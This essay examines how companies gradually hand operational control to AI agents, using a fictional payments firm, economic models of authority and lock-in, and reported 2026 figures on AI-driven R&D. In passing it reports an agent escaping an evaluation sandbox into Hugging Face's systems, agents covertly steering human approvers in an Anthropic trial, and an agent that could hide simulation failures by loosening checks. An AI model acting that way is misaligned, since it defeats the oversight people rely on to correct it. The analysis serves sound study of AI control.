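# Lock-in and the gradual handover of operational control to an AI system inside a company

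## Operational control and what it means to hand it over

In a gradual handover of operational control to an AI system, a company lets software built on an AI model take over running part of its work, one small permission at a time. At first people do the work and the software advises them. Later the software does the work and people approve it, and eventually people only read a weekly summary. Each step can make sense at the time. The worry is lock-in, where leaving an arrangement is so expensive or difficult that it persists even if a better one exists. The company may find that its staff can no longer check, replace or stop the system without more expense or disruption than it would accept. The opposing view is that this is delegation, which every large organisation depends on, and that companies undo such arrangements all the time.

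AI developers are the most discussed examples because they use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. But the same question arises in any company that gives an AI system access to its servers or bank account.

### Agents, harnesses, permissions and monitors

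An AI model on its own takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The tools may be a search function, a company database, or a whole computer with its keyboard and screen. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent reads the error output, changes the settings and resubmits the job, and the result becomes its next input. The model is now part of a control loop instead of an source of advice. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, and either change would hide the evidence that the physics had gone wrong.

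The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. Permissions are rules about what the agent may do, such as which databases it may read, which commands it may run and how much money it may pay out. Commonly, the harness runs pre-approved commands automatically and asks a person before running anything else. Engineers may also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a mistake can affect.

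A log records what the agent did. Nobody has time to read all of it, so companies use monitors, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that read an agent's activity and flag what looks wrong. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, September 2026) reports that Anthropic runs monitors at two points. One checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Another reads the activity afterwards and flags suspicious stretches for more automated review, and a small number of the most urgent cases reach a person.

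### A payments firm

This example uses a fictional payments firm, and all its figures are invented. The firm moves money between shoppers and online shops. Its 20-person operations team releases new versions of the firm's software, responds to incidents (such as an outage or a run of double charges) and handles refunds.

In month 0 the team installs an agent that reads logs and customer claims and suggests what to do. By month 6 the agent pays refunds under $50 on its own and drafts software releases, which an engineer carries out. By month 12 the agent carries out the releases too, once an engineer clicks to approve them, and at night it may restart services or undo a recent release without waking anyone. In month 15 the team adds another AI model to review releases, and the engineers now look mainly at the ones that model flags. By month 21 the refund limit is $2,000. The agent now proposes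 which releases go out and in what order, and decides which incidents to phone a person about. The number of releases has grown from 10 a week to 60.

In month 24, the head of operations still signs off on every release, as the company's rules have required since before the agent arrived. No one decided during those two years that the agent should run operations.

### Four powers, each with a time limit

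Operational control is the power to direct, check, correct and stop day-to-day work in time to make a difference. The timing matters as much as these powers, and how much time there is depends on the work.

Directing means telling the agent, before it starts, what to aim at and what to leave alone. If the agent begins on a release ten minutes after a request arrives, an instruction given the next morning comes too late to direct it. Checking means learning what the agent has done, or is about to do, well enough to judge it and in time to change the outcome. The payments firm has to check a refund before the evening payout file goes to the bank. Correcting means undoing or repairing what the agent did. The team can cancel a wrong refund with a keystroke until the file goes, but after that it has to ask the customer for the money back.

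Stopping means halting the agent, and it is the power whose dependence on time is easiest to see. Suppose a faulty release double-charges 200 customers a minute. A halt after 15 minutes leaves 3,000 people to repay, and a halt after three hours leaves 36,000. If the firm can correct about 5,000 double charges before shops start to leave, it has the power to stop after 15 minutes but not after three hours, even though the same person is authorised to press the same button both times.

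Researchers who study AI developers use a similar definition. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a generic AI developer whose staff use coding agents inside the company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer "reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or to society. "Audit", "reverse" and "halt" correspond to check, correct and stop. "Constrain" is narrower than direct. Prohibitions are easier to enforce than instructions, and a sandbox can keep constraining an agent long after people have stopped choosing what it works on.

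Their threshold is also higher. Ordinary bad software and weak governance count only if they plausibly contribute to that state. The payments firm could miss a few hundred wrong refunds before it sends the payout file. It would then lose operational control over refunds for an evening, but it would not be close to a loss of control in their sense.

Other writers define loss of control differently. Carlucci and colleagues note that some reserve the term for a permanent and irrecoverable loss of human oversight, while others apply it to any temporary deviation from intended behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes increasing degrees, from deviations, through "bounded" loss of control, which can do great damage but which people can still contain, to "strict" loss of control. For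 a company deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions, the definition with a time window is the most useful of these, because staff can test it by planting a bad change and timing the repair.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a generic company that logs and monitors its agents, sandboxes at least some of them, and ordinarily requires a person to review agent-written code before it enters the codebase. They assembled this picture from public documents and do not claim that every developer matches it. They argue that even in a company this careful, the conditions for losing control can build up gradually, without any single dramatic failure. The causes include slow monitoring and drifting habits.

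### Formal and real authority

The head of operations at the payments firm has the same right to refuse a release in month 24 as in month 0, but refusing may no longer be a realistic option. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, for instance, but top executives may dominate the board and may themselves rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows far more than she does and their aims are similar enough.

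In a simplified version of their model, the boss is a manager and the subordinate, whom economists call "the agent", is an AI agent. They must choose among several projects that look identical from outside. The manager has probability E of learning everything about the projects, and the agent has probability e. Otherwise, each learns nothing. An informed manager picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent has proposed. An uninformed manager approves what an informed agent proposes. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

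The manager therefore decides in a share E of cases, and the agent decides in a share (1 − E)e. Take a capable agent with e = 0.95:

| Manager's chance of being informed (E) | Share of cases the agent decides, (1 − E)e | Who holds formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | Manager |
| 0.1 | 86% | Manager |
| 0.01 | 94% | Manager |

E can fall sharply even if everyone keeps working hard. Say an engineer at the payments firm needs two hours to understand a release well enough to judge it, and learns nothing from a quick look. At 10 releases a week, proper review takes 20 hours. The team spends 10, so E is 0.5. At 60 releases a week, proper review takes 120 hours. The team now spends 12, so E is 0.1. The engineers spend two more hours a week on review than before, but the agent's share of the decisions has risen from about half to six in seven.

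In the full model the manager also chooses how hard to look. Let B be her profit from the best project, and let α (alpha) be the fraction of B she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead instead. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence; it measures how well the agent's choices suit her. If becoming informed with probability E costs her g(E), her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

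and she does best where (1 − αe)B = g′(E), that is, where a little more checking costs exactly what it brings in. The left side shrinks as e or α grows. So the more capable and the more trusted the agent, the less a sensible manager checks. With a cost function picked purely for easy arithmetic, g(E) = BE²/2, the answer is E = 1 − αe. Hold α at 0.9 and let the agent improve from e = 0.5 to e = 0.95. The manager's E drops from 0.55 to about 0.15, and the share of cases the agent decides rises from 23% to 81%. Nobody changed a rule, and the manager made no mistake.

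All of this depends on the uninformed manager's approval, which is rational only under certain conditions. Congruence has to be above zero. Aghion and Tirole also assume that even a project the manager would not have chosen is at least as good for her as no project. In a footnote they relax this assumption and let one of the candidate projects lose money. The uninformed manager can then use her formal authority to withhold approval until the agent produces information that rules the bad project out, but this works only if the information is "hard", meaning she can verify it. A test result she can rerun is hard information, unlike a fluent paragraph from the agent on why a release is safe.

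A cruder rule than theirs shows how much the stakes matter. If a good proposal gains G, a bad one loses L, and the manager can only approve or refuse without reading it, she should approve when the chance that the proposal is good exceeds L/(G + L). If a correct refund saves the firm $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $60, the threshold is 92%. If a good release brings in $2,000 and a bad one costs $200,000, it is 99%. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the manager can reasonably approve refunds unread, but doing the same with releases would lose the firm money on average. The 95% figure also depends on somebody having checked the agent's work. Once checking becomes less frequent, the manager is relying on a figure measured on an older agent doing older work.

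Urgency also pushes towards approval. Aghion and Tirole consider the case where the manager can start investigating only after the proposal arrives, and investigating delays the benefit. Suppose there is an outage at the payments firm. The agent's fix is worth 90% of the best possible fix, and the manager, if she investigates, starts with about a one-in-two chance per hour of finding the best one. Delaying by an hour loses 0.9 of an hour's benefit, but gives her a one-in-two chance of gaining an extra 0.1 for every hour the fix stays in use. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain equals the loss if the fix is used for 18 hours (0.5 × 0.1 × 18 = 0.9). If a permanent repair will replace the fix by morning, she should approve it at once without investigating.

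Applied to AI agents, Aghion and Tirole's theory of human subordinates overstates the case for not checking in one respect. In their model, a subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, because he gains more from being informed when his own choice is likely to stand. This gives the boss a reason not to check, strong enough that the best-run firm deliberately overloads its managers. There is no obvious equivalent for an AI agent, whose probability of being informed, e, depends mostly on its model and harness. The remaining reason not to check the agent is that checking takes time and money.

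The theory is too optimistic in another respect. Aghion and Tirole take α as given and assume the manager knows it, but with an AI agent α is uncertain. The agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer or user did not intend, and Pistillo and colleagues stress that AI companies cannot yet rule this out for their own models. At E = 0.1 and e = 0.95, the manager's expected gain before checking costs is 0.87B if α is 0.9 and 0.53B if α is 0.5. The agent decides 86% of cases either way, and the two situations can look alike to her for some time.

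Pistillo and colleagues cite Aghion and Tirole's 1997 paper for the claim that people who approve an agent's proposals tend to ratify them. The paper explains why ratifying can be rational, but it has no data on how often it happens, and Aghion and Tirole concede that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest counting how often managers overrule subordinates, but note that subordinates learn not to propose what will be rejected. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberately flawed proposals and recording the share that people reject, which comes close to measuring E directly.

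Most companies let subordinates act without prior approval and step in afterwards if something looks bad. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and add a cost c of reversing a project once it has begun. A manager who discovers that a better course was available will reverse the project only if the benefit of switching exceeds c. If undoing a release at the payments firm costs $20,000 in lost work, any release that is less than $20,000 worse than it should have been stays in place, even if the head of operations knows about it. This is ordinary and often sensible, which is the best reason to doubt that handing work to an AI agent is anything new. It stays sensible as long as c stays small, which depends on what the company builds on the agent's work.

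### Doing, reviewing and deciding

"The agent runs releases" can describe very different arrangements. Pistillo and colleagues call the handover of control in AI research and development "Handoff", and divide it into executing work, reviewing it, and making decisions. Review includes watching for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of plans and results. Decision-making includes setting direction (which questions to pursue and which experiments to run) and authorisation (whether to go ahead with steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if wrong). They consider Handoff complete only when AI agents have the ability and the authority to do all of this with no human involved.

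The payments firm handed these over at different times. The agent was doing small refunds by month 6 and releases by month 12. The firm handed over much of the reviewing in month 15, when another model began to read releases first, and direction around month 21, when the agent started proposing what to release and when. It has never formally handed over authorisation.

Pistillo and colleagues regard the handover of decision-making as the point where risk rises sharply, but Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic suggests that much of the rise can come earlier. E falls when people stop reviewing, and once it reaches 0.1 the agent settles most outcomes, no matter who signs off. On this reading, the change at the payments firm in month 15 mattered more than the one in month 21. It would have looked like a safety improvement at the time, and perhaps it was one, if the reviewing model caught faults that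 tired engineers missed. A similar concern leads DeBardeleben to the design rule that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

Several organisations now use a six-step scale for how far a task has been automated. It comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, and Epoch AI wanted a more detailed breakdown for AI research. The paper lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. Anthropic adopted the scale with the labels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The right-hand column below applies it to refunds at the payments firm.

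| Level | Meaning on Epoch AI's scale | Refunds at the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part | A clerk reads the claim and pays it |
| AL1 | Marginal: the odd lookup or a polished sentence | The clerk has a chatbot tidy the letter |
| AL2 | Assists: parts go faster, a person drives and reviews everything | The agent fetches the payment history |
| AL3 | Collaborates: AI does large pieces under close direction, a person makes the calls | The agent drafts a decision, and the clerk settles it |
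| AL4 | Leads: AI does most of the task from a broad request, a person supervises and approves | The agent handles claims from start to finish, and the clerk approves the day's batch |
| AL5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | The agent finds, judges and pays claims unsupervised |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on Anthropic's figures, defines AL5 as the level at which a system identifies a problem, decides how to address it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution, all without people. Anthropic reports no measured work at that level, though it put AL4 at 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026.

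Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective. Each rating also applies to a single task, so an average can mislead. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may remain slightly involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. Automation levels also do not measure what an agent can access. An AL4 agent with a $50 refund limit gets the same score as one with the password to the production servers, so Pistillo and colleagues would plot permissions and resources on a separate axis.

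For operational control, the awkward boundary is between AL4 and AL5, because it depends on whether a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. If that person is informed in only one case out of a hundred, the task still rates as AL4 because a human approves the outputs, even though the agent in effect decides 94% of the time. The scale records only the formal arrangement, so E has to come from another source. Anthropic seems to accept this, since its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents as a separate measurement from the share of R&D that AI performs.

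### What sets handover apart

Companies have long automated fixed tasks without losing control of them. Suppose the payments firm had a script that refunds any charge under $20 when the courier's system marks a parcel as lost. Somebody on the team wrote the rule, anyone there can read it, and the script does the same thing every time, so E is high before the script runs. Aghion and Tirole built their model for decisions that are not routine, where neither side knows the payoffs at the outset. It therefore applies to an agent that reads a customer's complaint and judges whether to pay, but not to the script. The distinction can blur when a script grows so old and tangled that nobody understands it any more, because the company then has much the same problem without any AI.

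Outsourcing is closer to a gradual handover because it gives discretion to an outsider. But it usually starts on a known date, with a contract that sets out who may decide what. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company openly transfers some formal authority, whereas in a gradual handover it keeps formal authority but loses real authority. Outsourcing also gives the work to people and firms with something to lose. DeBardeleben argues that institutions can trust a human operator they cannot watch because she knows, before she acts, that she may lose her job or professional standing over a bad decision. Engineers can retrain an AI system, restrict it or switch it off, but the system has no career at stake when it picks an action. He calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

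DeBardeleben considers the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that it works tolerably well for regulators and courts to hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible. He thinks this is partly right, but that liability affects the agent only through the limits, reviews and records the company puts in place beforehand. Where those are weak, liability mostly takes effect after the damage is done. If an agent rented from a vendor makes 36,000 double charges, the payments firm may well have someone to sue, but it will still have to refund the charges.

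A sudden loss of control is the easiest case to distinguish from a handover, because nobody grants the powers involved. In July 2026 an agent in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 actions over several days. A handover has no such break-in to investigate, because somebody approved every permission the agent uses. Carlucci and colleagues passed over several standard methods of risk analysis partly because those methods involve looking for a triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. A handover can also make a sudden loss of control more damaging. If the agent at the payments firm escapes its limits in month 3, it can misprice some suggestions, but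 in month 24 it starts with the right to release software and pay out $2,000 at a time.

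## How far the handover has gone and why the next step is taken

Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each measured their own use of AI. At Anthropic, AI now writes nearly all the code, and at OpenAI, AI agents run for more hours than the researchers work. These figures are much weaker evidence about who makes the decisions than about how much of the work AI does.

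### Doing the work

Anthropic tracks what share of the code accepted into its shared codebase is written by Claude. Before it released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic put it at more than 80% in May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues quote a company figure of more than 90% for November.

Code share measures only who wrote the code, so it is the same whether an engineer reads every line and sends half the drafts back or just clicks approve. It also measures quantity, which can grow faster than productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code share can rise by at most ten more percentage points, but engineers could keep handing over reviewing and deciding long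 after it stops rising.

OpenAI counts agent workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June the agents' total was still below the humans'. OpenAI's November update gives 5.7, but accounts differ on the unit. Pistillo and colleagues report 5.7 agent workdays per workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May level. If researchers work five days in seven, Infobae's figure equals about eight agent workdays per human workday. The growth is large on either version, though 3.1 and 5.7 may not be directly comparable.

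An agent can run for eight hours without making progress, so running time doesn't measure how much work it completes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update, also estimates how often agents finish a task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of the cases where researchers asked them to monitor a training run, 35% where they had to launch one, and 25% where they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae reports that OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take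 people substantial effort to correct.

So a researcher who gives an agent a typical task of four to eight hours still has to step in about two times out of three. Even so, when OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers give a first hint of what a team would put up with to avoid losing its agents.

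### Deciding what to do

Anthropic provides the main figure on how much decision-making has passed to AI. It reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is level AL4 on a scale from AL0 to AL5. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. Since Anthropic reports nothing at AL5, roughly two thirds of the work must be at AL3, where AI does large pieces and people still make the decisions.

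Anthropic's own models made these ratings. A model that interpreted "most of the task" too loosely would inflate the level, and outsiders can't check how loosely it did so. But a constant bias would not easily produce a rise from 1% to 26% in six months, so the upward trend is more believable than the level.

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies increasingly hand high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment decisions, to AI agents. This doesn't follow, because at AL4 people still supervise and approve the work. The body of their report fits the evidence better. In a footnote, they claim only that people plausibly no longer have to make granular decisions. Later, they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover and say that consequential go/no-go decisions rest with senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists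 and safety committees.

OpenAI's account is similar. According to Help Net Security, people set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August, but agents were still rarely used for high-level planning. OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Researchers working on pretraining (the first stage of training) credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said an idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

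An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 bears on whether agents could make more of the decisions. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

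For the other experiment, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step, and another Claude judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the results are not evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. They do show quick improvement at the small, day-to-day research decisions that "leads" already covers.

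Pistillo and colleagues could have made a better argument for their summary. Approval can be a mere formality, as at the payments firm, and they cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour and people chose that option 86% of the time. If approvals at AL4 often work like this, agents already decide more than the definition implies, but the 26% figure doesn't show whether approvals do work this way.

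### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the most thorough outside check of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that speedup is due to AI. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

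METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes largely from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of method matters more than this interval suggests. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and a drop to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

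METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, a company working at 2.0 times its old pace would work at about 1.2 times that old pace without AI. Other causes probably contributed more in late 2025.

Staff estimates are far higher. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These estimates come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and there is good reason to discount them. METR (2026) had already given several reasons in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing,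 and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Readers cannot check most of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's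 own team. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access and free use of their models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the company's August account with the internal data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." If this is right, a company can be some months behind in describing its own handover, even when it is trying to measure it.

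None of this measures control directly. Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people and less from fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that this may soon change. Anthropic's account agrees with the ratings above, where AL3 is still much more common than AL4.

### Agents in other companies

Comparable figures for ordinary companies are harder to find, and those from AI vendors measure how much their tools are used. Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (recorded changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub, about 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Most companies keep their code private, so the share inside them could be higher or lower.

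eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, which covers 2025 data, reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. It would be easy to read this as eight in ten businesses letting an agent act without approval, but the number describes how the request reached the model and what the model did with it. Suppose the payments firm's software sends every customer complaint to Claude for a two-line summary. Each of those requests is automated, even if a clerk reads the summary and decides every refund herself. A later edition of the same research comes closer to the question. Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a set of questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025, including how much autonomy the user had given it. Autonomy within a conversation is still different from permission to release software or pay out money, which depends on the harness that each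 company builds.

### Why the next step looks worth taking

A company that has handed over one step of a process has a stronger reason to hand over the next. The principle is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers that split a job among several processors. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The part that stays slow soon dominates. Take an invented software release that needs six days of coding, three of review and one of approval, one after the other, and assume that each step becomes ten times faster once the company hands it to AI. Coding is 60% of the job, so the whole becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. Even instant coding would only make it 2.5 times faster, because four days of human work remain.

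| Step that goes to AI | Length of the release | Share of remaining time saved | Share saved if this step had gone first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 to 4.6 days | 54% | 54% |
| Review | 4.6 to 1.9 days | 59% | 27% |
| Approval | 1.9 to 1.0 days | 47% | 9% |

Review takes three days, and handing it over saves 2.7 of them whether or not coding has already been handed over. The order therefore makes no difference to a company that cares only about the delay on a single release. A company that wants as many releases as possible gains more from handing over review after coding. In 100 working days, doing so raises the number of releases from about 22 to 53, whereas handing over review first would raise it from 10 to about 14.

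Pistillo and colleagues claim that each further handover yields a greater speed-up than the last. In the example, this holds for the number of extra releases (about 12, then 31, then 47) but not for the percentages, because handing over approval saves a smaller share than handing over review did. It is safer to say that each step yields more than it would have if taken earlier.

This can reverse a decision even when the agent has not improved. Suppose a good release earns $20,000 and a bad one costs $2 million, the same ratio as at the payments firm. Suppose also that one release in 500 reaches the approver with a serious fault, and that she catches all of them. At the start, the company earns about $200,000 per 100 days if it keeps her and about $175,000 if it replaces her, so she stays. Once AI does the coding and the review, the company earns about $1.05 million with her and $1.6 million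 without her. The fault rate and the cost of a fault have not changed, but her one day of work now takes up more than half of the schedule, and a manager would be right to question it.

The Next Web reports that human review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. According to an Anthropic report from October 2026 quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's formula, an infinitely fast model would shorten such a session by only a fifth, while removing the waits would make it five times faster. This calculation overstates how much the waits slow the company, because one person can run several sessions at once and a waiting agent costs little. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at the same time at peak.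 But each extra session gives the person running it more to read.

The arithmetic shows only that the slow step is worth speeding up, and handing it to AI is one way to do that. If the company in the example added reviewers and halved the review time, the release would drop from 4.6 to 3.1 days, saving 33%. But it would have to keep adding reviewers as the agents' output grew, and a rival that handed review to AI would probably move faster. The assumed tenfold speedup is also optimistic. If the AI reviewer passed a quarter of releases back to a person for the full three days, handing over review would save 42% rather than 59%.

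### Faster steps and useful output

The argument depends on the extra output being useful. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's warning that more lines of code do not necessarily mean research progress. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company links this to more available computing power as well as to Codex.

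At Anthropic, the measured gain in results is much smaller than the gains in code output and self-reported productivity. Its engineers merged eight times as much code, staff later felt 12 times as productive, and METR put the improvement in the models at about double. These figures cover different periods and groups, so the gap between them is only suggestive. One explanation is that the first two figures are inflated. Another is that staff are right about their own tasks, but the rest of the process limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If 55% of a process becomes 12 times as fast and the other 45% doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes about twice as fast.

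METR's doubling is still evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that all this activity produces nothing useful. But it is a gain in benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, which is not what most companies sell. An ordinary firm can run out of uses for speed much sooner than an AI developer can. Suppose the customers of the firm in the example can use only about 50 releases in 100 days. The firm reaches that number once AI does the coding and the review. Replacing the approver would then add nothing to sales, but would let through a $2 million fault about once in every 500 releases.

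## Lock-in and how it differs from ordinary dependence

Handing coding to AI makes it more worthwhile to hand over review as well, and this can lead a company to give up much of its operational control. Even then, the company may still be able to take that control back. Plenty of companies rely on a supplier every hour of the day but could leave it within a month.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

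Path dependence means that early steps change which later steps are available or worth taking. A sunk cost is money a company has already spent and cannot recover. A switching cost is what a company would have to spend to leave one arrangement for another. It may be the cost of exchanging one AI system for another (a replacement cost) or of returning the work to people or simpler software (a removal cost). Lock-in occurs when the switching cost is high enough to keep a company from moving to a better arrangement.

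Suppose the present arrangement is worth v a year to the company and the best alternative is worth w. Moving costs K, and the company plans T years ahead. Ignoring interest, moving pays when

(w − v)·T > K

Sunk costs do not appear in the formula. The company will move only if the alternative is better by more than K/T a year, so K/T roughly measures how locked in the company is. Moving always costs something, so every company is slightly locked in, and the term is useful only when K/T is large.

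Say the payments firm spent $400,000 installing its agent. A rival agent would save it $150,000 a year, and moving would cost $100,000. The $400,000 is a sunk cost and the $100,000 is a switching cost, but the firm is not locked in, because the savings would exceed the cost of moving within a year. The firm can also have path dependence without lock-in. Suppose its first agent happened to sort incidents into five severity levels, and every report since has used the same five. An early accident shaped the later work, but a script could rename the levels in an afternoon.

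If moving instead costs $1.2 million and the firm plans five years ahead, K/T is $240,000 a year. That exceeds the rival's $150,000 advantage, so the firm keeps the worse agent. Rapid progress in AI can make this worse by shortening T. A company that expects a still better agent next year has only a year to earn back the cost of moving to the current rival.

### How sensible choices add up to lock-in

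The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how lock-in happens. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that chance events can lock an economy into a technology, even when a better one is available. Arthur was writing about markets, but the model also works for teams in one company that choose between two AI tools, A and B.

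The teams choose one after another, in random order, and keep what they chose. Half prefer A by 3 points and half prefer B by 3. Each earlier adoption adds 0.5 to a tool's value for everyone, perhaps because colleagues have already connected it to the company's databases and found its faults. If a teams have chosen A and b teams have chosen B, the tools are worth:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
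| To a team that prefers A | 3 + 0.5a | 0.5b |
| To a team that prefers B | 0.5a | 3 + 0.5b |

A team that prefers B will still take A once 0.5(a − b) is more than 3, which happens when A leads by more than 6 teams. Suppose 9 of the first 11 teams took A. The twelfth team prefers B, but it takes A because A is worth 4.5 to it and B is worth 4. If the thirteenth team also prefers B, A is worth 5 to it and B is still worth 4. From the twelfth team on, every team takes A regardless of its preference, and each one widens A's lead.

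The order in which teams choose therefore determines the outcome. If a company has a hundred teams, fifty of each kind, and the two kinds alternate, neither option ever leads by more than one team and the company ends up evenly split. But if the first seven teams to choose all happen to prefer A, all hundred end up with A.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation, treats tool A's lead over its rival as a random walk. The lead goes up or down by one with equal chance until either tool is 7 ahead, which is the point of no return. This assumes that a team that finds the tools equally good follows its own preference. From a lead of x, A's chance of taking over is (x + 7)/14, which is 50% at the start and 71% with a lead of 3.

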